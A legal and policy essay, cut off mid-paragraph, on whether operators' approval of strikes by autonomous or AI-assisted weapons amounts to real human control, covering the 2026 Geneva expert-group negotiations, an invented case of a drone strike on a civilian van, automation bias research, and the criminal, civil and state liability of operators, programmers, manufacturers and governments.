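# The Façade of Human Control over Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Liability of Operators, Programmers and Manufacturers

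## Autonomous weapons, the people behind them and the kinds of liability

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once someone activates it, can identify, select and engage (attack) a target without a human doing those tasks. Such weapons range from ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles to drones that search an area for vehicles. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of their use on the battlefield.

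Governments often answer worries about lethal autonomous weapons by keeping a person in the process who approves each attack or can stop it. They can then certify the weapon as under human control. But that control is nominal if the person cannot in practice judge or prevent an attack, and they may have only a few seconds, a poor image and no real authority to refuse. When such a weapon kills unlawfully, the operator can blame the software, the programmer can blame the operator, and the manufacturer can point to the government that accepted the product. This raises the question of whether official approval of a weapon also shields the people who built and used it.

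### What makes a weapon autonomous

A much-quoted definition, in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* quotes the rest of the definition, which expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The Congressional Research Service (2026) observes that the definition is based on the operator's role, not the machine's sophistication. A weapon without artificial intelligence can therefore be autonomous, and on a broad reading even a naval mine qualifies. According to the Turkish outlet A News, the distinguishing feature in practice is that the person who activates the weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

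A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in the relevant sense. It may hold its own course, and software may steady its camera, but a person at a distant console finds the target, decides to attack and releases the weapon.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or attacks to a person who formally decides. It might flag a vehicle in a video feed or rank a list of buildings. It cannot fire anything on its own, so it falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon and has received less attention as a result. In *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Dutch government advisory committee, Boutin (2021) complained that the focus on autonomous weapons tends to obscure other military uses of AI that raise equally urgent legal questions.

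### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the system attacks only after a person approves. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) equates this with the US category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected. Its example is "fire and forget" guided missiles. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, a soldier finds a tank, locks the missile's seeker onto it and fires, and the missile then steers itself.

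With a human on the loop, the system attacks without waiting for approval while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, can detect an incoming missile and open fire by itself under criteria that the crew has set. Its designers allowed this because a crew that had to approve every burst would often approve too late. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the individual attack. The Israeli Harpy, a small aircraft with a warhead, flies over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives into a radar when it finds one.

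The Phalanx and the Harpy are both autonomous weapons under the American definition. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it.

The term "in the loop" covers different degrees of human involvement. A Javelin gunner finds the tank himself, and the missile then guides itself to it. An operator at a screen who approves a target that software has found is also in the loop, because nothing fires until the operator agrees, but the machine has done the finding and choosing. Classification can depend on whether pressing "approve" counts as selecting a target.

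### The September 2026 dispute over classification

Governments argued over almost exactly this in Geneva, in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Its last session under a three-year mandate ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The group spent much of the first day on paragraph 25 of the draft report, which describes the weapons the document covers. The chair's draft, which Sari (2026) compares with the American definition, covered any set of weapons and linked technology that can find, choose and attack a target without the operator taking part in those steps.

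The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the opening day, shows that delegations disagreed over whether the text should refer to a weapon's design purpose. China wanted it to cover weapons "designed to be used to kill people" that are also capable of doing so. India also preferred to include "designed to", but did not insist. Switzerland objected that the phrase would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated design purpose. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, was also wary of the phrase because of an earlier protocol to the same treaty. That protocol covers incendiary weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and states have argued ever since about munitions that burn people badly but were designed to produce smoke.

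Russia, the United States and India also asked for a reference to lethal force or to death. Russia's version would have excluded attacks that destroyed only infrastructure. France opposed defining lethality, arguing that the law of armed conflict does not define it.

The argument most relevant to human approval was about an exception in the draft. A system falls outside the description when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. Setting a general target profile in advance is not enough. Brazil understood the exception as a way to spare existing fire-and-forget missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, feared that "group of targets" could mean a whole class, such as tanks in general, so that a weapon sent to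 hunt any tank it met would be exempt. Pakistan raised the same objection on operational grounds, arguing that soldiers define groups by their characteristics and that if such a group counts as specific, the exception makes the rule ineffective. Brazil also worried about a weapon that receives a specific target and then circles for hours or days while circumstances on the ground change, so it proposed that personnel should have to determine the time and circumstances of the attack as well.

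On 4 September, before the group adopted the report, the chair put his understanding of the paragraph on record. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, he said the group had considered proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. He said, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." He also sided in substance with the ICRC and Pakistan on groups. In his view, a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified, and not a category within which the system determines what to attack. He did not address Brazil's point about time.

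A manufacturer might sell a drone with an approval button even though the drone can find, choose and strike a vehicle alone. Under a design test, the company could cite the user manual as evidence that it designed the drone for human approval, which would place the drone outside the category. Under a capability test, that argument fails because the button affects how an army uses the drone but does not change its abilities. If the army switches the button off, the drone can still strike alone.

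The company could also use the exception to argue that an operator who approves each strike has determined the specific target. The chair's statement does not settle this, but his phrase "themselves determined" counts against an operator who merely accepts what the software proposes. So does France's reading, on which the exception applies where a human does the targeting instead of the system. An operator who studies the scene and forms a view of the target may well meet this standard, but one who clears a queue of suggestions probably does not. On this reading, which seems the better one, the classification depends on what the operator actually does, and pressing a button to approve a strike is weak evidence of having determined the target.

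Russia and France both wanted the description of autonomous weapons to cover systems whose parts are in different places. Under that description, a recommendation program on a server and an armed drone several miles away can form one autonomous weapon if together they can complete an attack without a person. A firm that believes it sells only decision-support software may therefore be supplying part of such a weapon.

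None of this creates liability by itself. The report is not a treaty, and Türkiye put on record that it regards the paragraph as merely descriptive. The treaty's Review Conference in November 2026 extended the talks for two more years without agreeing to binding rules. Human Rights Watch notes that the final text dropped its references to design and development, the stage when programmers and manufacturers do their work. The American directive, as the annotated copy by Scharre (2023) shows, applies to the design, development and testing of these weapons as well as to their use.

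### The van: an invented case

The following case is invented. No real army, company or incident stands behind it.

An army uses a drone system that picks out vehicles and recommends attacks on them. The army has certified the system as "human in the loop" because an operator must approve every strike. In one two-hour shift, the system makes 120 recommendations, and the operator reviews each for about 20 seconds. Six of the recommendations (5 per cent) are wrong. In one case, the system has mistaken a van for a military vehicle. The operator approves the strike, and it kills the family inside.

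A recommendation arrives every minute on average, and reviewing them takes 40 minutes in total. An operator who approved all 120 without looking would be right 114 times, which is one reason the system could seem to work well judging by both its certificate and the daily experience of the shift.

Vans are also hard to judge as targets. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from objects that become military targets through their purpose, use or location. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but has gone back to carrying civilians before the strike. Like the bus, a van has to be judged by who is using it at that moment, and its shape reveals little about that.

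### The people and their duties

The operator is the person who activates, supervises or approves a weapon's attacks, here the one who approved the strike on the van. The commander is the superior who ordered or authorised the system's use and is responsible for subordinates. A programmer is anyone who designed, trained or coded the functions that find and select targets. A large system may have dozens of programmers at several firms. The manufacturer is the company that supplied the weapon or a main component, such as an AI model. The state is the one whose army certified the system and sent it into the conflict.

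Commanders have better access than operators to the relevant knowledge. Boutin points out that commanders can assess a system's reliability and ask for its technical specifications before they deploy it, whereas the operators who fire it can have limited control and little room for their own judgement. In the van case, the commander had time to ask about the error rate, while the operator had only 20 seconds and a picture.

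International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three basic duties on those who attack:

- **Distinction:** attackers must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not go ahead if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
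- **Precautions in attack:** attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

The van strike is mainly a problem of distinction and precautions. Nobody weighed the family's lives against a military gain, because nobody knew the family was there. These duties bind people and governments. By the end of 2025, delegates in Geneva had provisionally agreed in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

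### Four kinds of liability

"Who is liable?" can mean four different things, and each has its own defendant and its own standard.

| Kind | Who faces judgment | What the accusing side must prove | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | An individual, such as an operator, commander or programmer | A criminal act or omission, together with the state of mind that the crime requires (*mens rea*), such as intent or knowledge | Conviction and punishment, often prison |
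| Civil liability | A person, a company or, where the law allows it, a government | Harm to the claimant that the defendant caused, usually through carelessness or a defective product | Compensation |
| Military discipline | A serving member of the armed forces | Breach of an order, a regulation or a duty of the post | Reprimand, loss of rank or pay, or dismissal |
| State responsibility | The state itself | Conduct that international law attributes to the state and that breaches one of its international obligations | A duty to end the breach and make reparation |

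Criminal liability is the hardest kind to establish against the drone's operator. An operator who sincerely believed the van was a military vehicle may have lacked the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires, and Boutin expects this to make convictions of operators very difficult. An operator who skipped a second camera angle required by standing orders can be disciplined for that breach, whatever they believed about the van. Boutin considers civil liability the better fit for programmers, except where someone deliberately built the system to break the law.

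A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty and no damage occurs. Its responsibility can arise before a weapon is used, for instance if it buys a system without checking that its forces can use it lawfully. Boutin stresses that the different forms of responsibility are complementary and that more than one actor can be responsible for the same conduct. Acquitting the operator would therefore not clear the state or prevent the victims' relatives from pursuing the manufacturer. Whether all these forms of responsibility could fail at once, leaving what philosophers call a responsibility gap, is a separate dispute.

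An operator can offer the certificate as a reason for trusting the system, and a manufacturer can offer it as evidence that the customer knew what it was buying. In a claim against the state, the decision to certify is part of the conduct under examination, because the state issued the certificate.

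## What counts as human control of a weapon

The "human in the loop" certificate in the van case does not specify what the person approving each strike must know, how much time they need, or whether they can realistically refuse. Governments and campaigners have proposed several standards to settle these questions. The best known are "meaningful human control", "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the UN expert group's "control and human judgment". A weapon can meet one of these similar-sounding standards and fail another.

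### Meaningful, appropriate, context-appropriate

"Meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article requiring states to review new weapons. The philosopher Wood (2026) traces the phrase to the group's 2013 appeal to the British government for a robust definition of "meaningful human control over individual attacks". "Individual attacks" means that a person has to control each attack, so a general permission to hunt tanks across a valley for a day would not be enough. The group said little at first about what made control meaningful, and in 2018 scholars still complained that policy-makers and engineers lacked a detailed theory. A usable definition is that a person has the information, time, ability and authority to judge an attack and prevent it.

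Moyes (2020), in *Target profiles*, later described what a weapon does once human engagement ends. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, software analyses the data, and the weapon applies force at a particular time and place if the data meet certain conditions. All this happens inside an "envelope" of time and space. Human control therefore depends partly on how big the envelope is, because much less is left to the machine in ten seconds over open sea than in ten hours over a town.

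The American directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The system must also be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on its status, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. But "appropriate" sets no fixed level, and the phrase does not tie the judgment to each attack. A commander who studies the area, chooses the weapon and sets its limits could argue that the judgment was complete before launch.

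By 2025 the UN group was working with a third phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suggests that some states had come to see the campaigners' term as too political. The new phrase did not settle when a person must exercise control. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a campaigners' bulletin on the talks from Reaching Critical Will, says delegates were asked whether the phrase allowed for indirect control in some situations, such as before the system selects and engages a target. In a debate that the United Nations transcribed in September 2026, Israel's delegate recalled that Israel was among the states that objected to joining judgment and control in a single term.

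### Judgment and control

Israel's objection has some merit, because judgment and control are different. Judgment means working out whether an attack would be lawful, while control means being able to make the weapon act on that judgment. The British delegation said in the same United Nations debate that people make the legally required judgments about expected harm and military advantage, and that measures of control give effect to those judgments.

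A person can have one without the other. A commander may know exactly how a circling drone will behave but be unable to recall it when a school bus drives into the area. The operator in the van case could have stopped the strike by withholding approval but, with only 20 seconds, had little basis for deciding to do so.

During the September talks, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", and delegations spent much of an afternoon on the change. Israel welcomed it because the old phrase, read as one concept, could imply that a person must keep control of the system while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgment through the system's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. Portugal worried that the new order would lose the point that control must be human. The United Kingdom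 replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that the law may require. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but accepted the new one.

Singapore objected to a related proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgment throughout the system's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where a person would often act too late, as with the Phalanx. Any standard that requires a human decision on every shot faces this difficulty.

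The Red Cross took a position between the two camps. It told the group that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. This seems the most useful formulation because it makes control depend on whether someone could anticipate and limit what would happen on the ground, which an approval button may or may not help them do.

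### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a fuller theory from "guidance control", an older idea about free will. It holds that people control an action when the mechanism that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived two conditions for meaningful human control from this idea.

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. These include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank.
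- **Tracing:** the system's behaviour must lead back to at least one person who properly understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

A homing missile meets both conditions fairly well. The gunner has seen a tank and has a reason to destroy it, and the missile follows only that tank. The missile's response to reasons is limited, since it will not turn away if the crew climbs out and surrenders, but its flight is so short that little is likely to change. Tracing is easy because the gunner knows what the missile does and chose to fire it.

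A landmine fails the tracking condition because it responds to pressure, so a bus can set off an anti-tank mine just as a tank can. Whether it meets the tracing condition is less clear. The condition holds on the day the mine is laid, because the soldier who lays it understands it well. But if the mine explodes five years later, after the front has moved and farmers have returned, the explosion traces back to a soldier who understood the area as it was when the mine was laid.

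A weapon with an approval button passes the test of responding to reasons if the operator has a clear picture, enough time and the power to refuse, because the operator can then respond to reasons that the software cannot. The van case fails this test because the presence of a family was a decisive reason against the strike but had no effect on it. Tracing requires a person with the relevant understanding, not just a name in the log, and no single person in the van case clearly had it. The log would identify the operator, who did not understand how the software told vans from military vehicles. A programmer may have understood that but known nothing about the street.

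Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to the many morally relevant features of their surroundings. Wood thinks this asks too much of a weapon. He imagines an office thermostat set to 72°F (about 22°C) on a day when a colleague visits whom the cold could make ill. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, but its owner still controls it, and if the colleague falls ill, the owner's forgetfulness is to blame. Similarly, someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle, but uses that control criminally. Wood adds that the law requires people, not weapons, to track reasons.

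The thermostat example is a good reply to the view that the weapon itself must reason. It is weaker if the system under examination includes the people and procedures around the weapon, because together they can respond to reasons or fail to. The rifle example also shows where the two sides disagree. The shooter controls the weapon but not where the bullets land, and where they land is what matters under the Red Cross's test.

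### Can limits set in advance be enough?

Wood argues that a person can control an "off-the-loop" weapon, one that nobody can guide or override after launch. He thinks the campaigners' standard is flawed because requiring a person to control every individual attack would prohibit anti-missile guns and the systems that protect tanks from incoming rockets, which hardly anyone objects to. The standard could even rule out an ordinary munition that splits into several warheads, since each strike might count as an attack. Wood calls the standard a ban in disguise. He also points out that in law an "attack" can be a larger concerted operation, so controlling the attack need not mean controlling each shot.

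On Wood's account, people control a weapon by limiting what it can do before they release it. Some limits are physical. A drone carrying one grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away. Other limits come from planning. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it out at night, when enemy tanks are in the field but farmers are very unlikely to be. They can also set which features an object must have before the weapon engages it.

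Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that control requires people in the policy loop. A weapon that works within well-chosen rules extends its user's will, whereas he calls systems that take over the user's decisions "will-offloading". His companion article, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), applies similar reasoning to the duty of distinction. He concludes that this duty limits when and where autonomous weapons may operate but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

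The argument rests on large assumptions, which Wood states openly. He assumes that the users act in good faith and know the weapon's weaknesses, and that the weapon does not learn while in use. He also accepts that precautions must increase with the distance and time between release and impact.

Opponents reply that no one can foresee the circumstances of each attack. Human Rights Watch (2025) told the expert group that the value of preset limits depends on their quality and on how far ahead someone sets them. Proportionality is especially hard to judge in advance because both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can change within minutes. For example, a planner who judged at noon that a lone tank was worth destroying has not judged whether to attack it at four, when a column of refugees is passing it.

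Sari supports this point with the duty to verify targets, which he divides into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the individual target. The duty applies to the actual person or object selected for attack. A planner can do much of the first three parts in advance for a whole class of objects. The fourth is a problem for Wood's position because an off-the-loop weapon chooses the individual target itself.

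Wood is right that control does not require a person at a button, and the campaigners' original wording is too broad if it rules out a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. But his examples are persuasive because they involve objects that are military by nature, at places and times with few civilians. In its August 2026 position, the ICRC (2026) similarly calls for restricting autonomous weapons to such objects and prohibiting those designed or used to target people directly. An ICRC (2026) advocacy paper adds limits on the area, duration, situations and scale of use to preserve human control and judgment.

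This reasoning does not apply to a van, because no limit set that morning can establish who will be using it when the strike happens. For such targets, the judgment has to come shortly before the attack, and the operator's approval has to be genuine.

### What the UN group adopted on 4 September 2026

The text of the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, changed repeatedly in the group's last year. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists three versions between the draft of 18 December 2025 and the final report: a new version in June, a draft report in July and a revised draft circulated the day before adoption. The December draft set out the control measures most fully. The chair's presentation of the report, delegates' statements and Human Rights Watch's account show what happened to those measures afterwards.

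| Element | December 2025 draft | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", to ensure compliance with international law and humanitarian law in particular | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly, to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict |
| Chain of command | A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations and due regard for ethics | The reference to ethics went; no delegation or campaigner named the chain of command as a loss |
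| Limits on use | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements; a defined perimeter; military objects only | The chair's late proposal left out the number of engagements, which several delegations wanted back |
| Mission parameters | The system cannot significantly change them without human intervention, including through real-time learning | Still in the text hours before adoption; France afterwards listed such limits as absent |
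| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself | In the draft at the start of the final week; not among the reported cuts |
| Design and development | Prohibitions and measures must be taken into account in design, development and use | References to design and development removed |

The row on mission parameters covers weapons that redefine their own task. Suppose a commander sends a drone to look for tanks in one valley for two hours, and the software, learning as it goes, begins to accept trucks. The commander's judgment no longer covers what the weapon is doing. On 4 September, hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye was still referring to a paragraph 36(d) on this subject, according to the United Nations transcript. It put on record that it understood the paragraph to allow autonomous functions within parameters a human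 had already authorised. A week later, at a preparatory meeting that the United Nations transcribed under the title *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed limits on a system changing its own parameters among the missing elements. Negotiators may have dropped the clause in the last hours, or kept a version that France considered too weak to count.

An earlier version from 2025, which Wood quotes, required that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. The December draft did not contain the phrase. The ideas had returned by 1 September 2026, when Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group, urged delegates to keep them. Human Rights Watch reported that they were gone again by the morning of 5 September.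 The chair's summary mentions a milder requirement, that people can understand the system's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The loss is serious for tracing, because an operator who cannot get an explanation of why the software marked a van is unlikely to understand what they are approving.

Human Rights Watch also objected that the report covers only humanitarian law, whereas the draft had covered all international law. The chair described the report's scope slightly more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict.

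States and the Red Cross also disagreed about how binding the measures were. The December draft said states "should" use them to ensure control. In the final week, Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked making essential safeguards optional, and that control exercised "indirectly" might become merely remote or procedural. The Red Cross regarded the measures as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary from case to case. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. After adoption, Panama regretted that the report still lacked practical guidance on applying human judgment and control, the guidance someone certifying a weapon would most need.

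### Who wants which standard

Russia says human control is important and that each state should choose its forms and methods. This would let a government define control, apply its own definition and certify the result. Russia also sees no convincing case for new restrictions and argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that its references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

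Austria holds that humans must always remain in control, and fears that a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law. It complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

The American position is harder to classify. The US delegation praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as critical advances, and wanted more work on how existing law applies to these weapons and on when states should review modified ones. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees AI initiating actions under human monitoring. If those actions include attacks, the monitor is on the loop. This arrangement can satisfy "appropriate levels of human judgment" if commanders have exercised enough judgment beforehand. It satisfies Article 36's standard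 only if the monitor can assess each attack and stop it in time. Human Rights Watch likewise argued in 2025 that the value of a kill switch depends on how long the operator has to intervene.

### Two more years

The Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains. In September, 70 of the treaty's 128 parties supported moving to negotiations, and in October 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for an instrument. But the conference worked by consensus, so majority support was not enough to secure a mandate.

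The UN talks ended early on Saturday 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Most states favoured binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument remained open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

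The September report therefore gives states a shared vocabulary but no binding definition. A government that certifies a weapon as under human control can still choose its own definition of control, and a court judging an unlawful killing will have to assess that definition under existing law.

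## How a person can approve an attack without controlling it

Under nominal control, a person's approval of an attack is only a formality. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues divide a working control loop into sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The van operator could intervene but could sense very little, and so had almost no basis for a decision.

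The label "human in the loop" does not reveal this weakness. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects that the meaning of the phrase depends on where one draws the loop. In his example, adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop covers driving the car, but only on the loop if it covers managing the speed. If an army draws the loop around the approval step, the person who approves an attack is always in the loop, even if that person does not control the attack.

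### Mistakes, delegation and deception

From outside, an honest mistake can look like a lack of real control. Suppose an operator had ten minutes, clear video from two angles and a commander who accepted refusals, but still mistook a civilian van for a military vehicle. That operator had control and used it badly. The test for control is whether a careful person in the same position would have had a fair chance of catching the error.

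Deliberate delegation is a different case. A ship's crew that sets the Phalanx gun to fire automatically has openly decided beforehand that nobody will judge each burst. Delegating a task to a machine can be safer. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) cites the US Navy's F/A-18 fighter, whose manual tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible. Control becomes nominal when an army credits the operator with a judgment that nobody makes, either at the moment of attack or earlier.

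A supplier that conceals its system's error rate deceives the army and the operator, but human control can be nominal even when the supplier is honest. If the maker of the van system had printed the 5 per cent error rate on the first page of the manual, the operator would have known that about six recommendations in the shift were wrong but would not have known which ones.

Human control can become nominal without anyone acting in bad faith. Engineers may add one-click approval to spare a tired operator some effort, a commander may ask for faster results because soldiers are under fire, and the official who signs the certificate may sincerely believe that a person checks every target. Within a single shift, the same operator may really control a strike on a tank in an open field and only nominally control the strike on the van.

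### What makes approval nominal

Lack of time is the most obvious cause. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that an object is a tank, but not to watch who gets in and out of a van. Lack of time is only part of the problem, though. The 120 reviews took 40 minutes of a two-hour shift, so the operator could have spent twice as long on each and still had 40 minutes left. The recommendations may have arrived in bursts, or the operator may have got into the habit of looking quickly.

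Extra time helps an operator only if there is something more to examine. An operator with no second camera, no contact with nearby troops and no intelligence file can only compare the system's label with the image the system used to assign it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, conclude that people contribute significantly only when they add something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information or a better ability to choose the action.

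Defaults can also favour approval. An interface might let an operator approve an attack with one key but require a written reason and a call to a superior to refuse it. For a supervisor on the loop, doing nothing counts as approval. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that written procedures can have the same effect. If an army's procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them, not with the operator's psychology. In its account of the 2003 Patriot air-defence accidents, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) mentions an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

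Armies buy decision-support systems largely to work faster and with fewer people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets in sensor data, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war. The corps needed twenty people, while the earlier cell had needed more than two thousand. That leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake, though it does not show that anyone's control was nominal. An operator who keeps refusing to approve attacks also slows everyone else down, and a commander sees the delay more easily than the error it prevented.

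A heavy workload seems to make people more likely to do what an automated system suggests. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 active-duty military aviators in a simulator as they managed several flight tasks at once. Automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable could take over some of the work, and the aviators were more likely to follow prompts to use it when their mental workload was higher. This was often sensible, because using the automation more improved their scores. The tasks did not involve choosing targets, but an army that gives operators more work should still expect them to accept more of what the system proposes.

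The last cause is that operators become less vigilant when the system is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The van operator met a wrong recommendation only once every 20 minutes on average. Suppose the manufacturer cut the error rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, so that a shift contained 1.2 wrong recommendations instead of six. If the operator relaxed as a result and caught 20 per cent of them instead of 90 per cent, 0.96 would get through on average, compared with 0.6 before. These catch rates are invented, but they show how a more accurate system could lead to more unlawful strikes. John Hawley, who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, wrote in a paper published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that the role automation leaves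 to people can be hard to prepare for and hard to perform.

### Villar's argument about target profiles

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic declined to let its language models be used in fully autonomous weapons, which escalated a dispute with the US Department of Defense. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, the legal scholar Villar objects that such a red line suggests that human approval of an attack is the central safeguard. She argues that with some decision-support systems this approval is only a "nominal input".

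Villar starts from the legal requirement that attackers make a qualitative judgment about particular circumstances. For example, a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection only while doing so, so an attacker must consider what the person is doing at that time. Decision-support systems work by correlation. They combine satellite images, phone signals and other data, select features that their training has made relevant, and produce profiles of targets that share those features, which may have no legal significance. Villar argues that the operator cannot make the legal assessment because the profile omits the circumstances that gave the data meaning. The operator's approval then gives the public a false impression that care was taken.

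Villar accepts that operators remain free to assess sensor data for themselves when software only displays it.

Her premise about the law is sound for people and for objects like the van. It matters less for a tank, although the attacker still has to consider any civilians nearby.

Profiles do remove context, but so do human analysts. An officer who reads a one-page summary from an intelligence cell has not seen the hours of video behind it. The officer can, however, telephone the analyst to ask why a van seemed suspicious, and learn that two men loaded mortar rounds into it at noon. Villar's argument is strongest when the software offers only a confidence score, because the operator then has no comparable way to recover the facts.

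Villar's argument is weakest where she says that a machine-made profile prevents the operator from gaining the necessary awareness. Whether it does depends on the equipment and procedures around it. Along with the recommendation, an army could give the operator live video, a record of the vehicle's movements and a line to an analyst. Villar accepts that a display alone leaves the operator's judgment intact, and adding a recommendation does not remove the display. The recommendation may discourage the operator from examining the display properly, but that is a psychological claim that needs experimental evidence.

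Villar may also concede too much about display tools. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on large language models that would merge battlefield data from many sources. Such an agent could choose which sensor to use next, which reports to rely on and how to reconcile them. In one example, a drone shows four vehicles, a ground patrol describes a small convoy and an intercepted message mentions fuel for trucks. The agent could settle on a single account before anyone had seen the three reports. The operator would then see an interpretation that looked like plain information.

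Davidovic concludes that human judgment becomes ineffective in the parts of the targeting process where such agents work. This conclusion applies only to a subset of agents, and Davidovic says it is unclear to what extent armies have used them. Still, the example makes it harder to distinguish presenting information from recommending a target. An operator with access to the original video and reports can avoid both problems if there is time to check them.

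### What the experiments found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. By the early 2000s, the engineer Mary Cummings was studying it in time-critical decision aids, including one for controllers who redirect the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Tests of a simple version of that aid showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. Horowitz and Kahn note that much of the earlier research was limited to aviation or used narrow samples.

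Their own experiment involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their visible features. They practised on five aircraft and then classified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers sometimes described the adviser as extensively tested and sometimes as still in testing.

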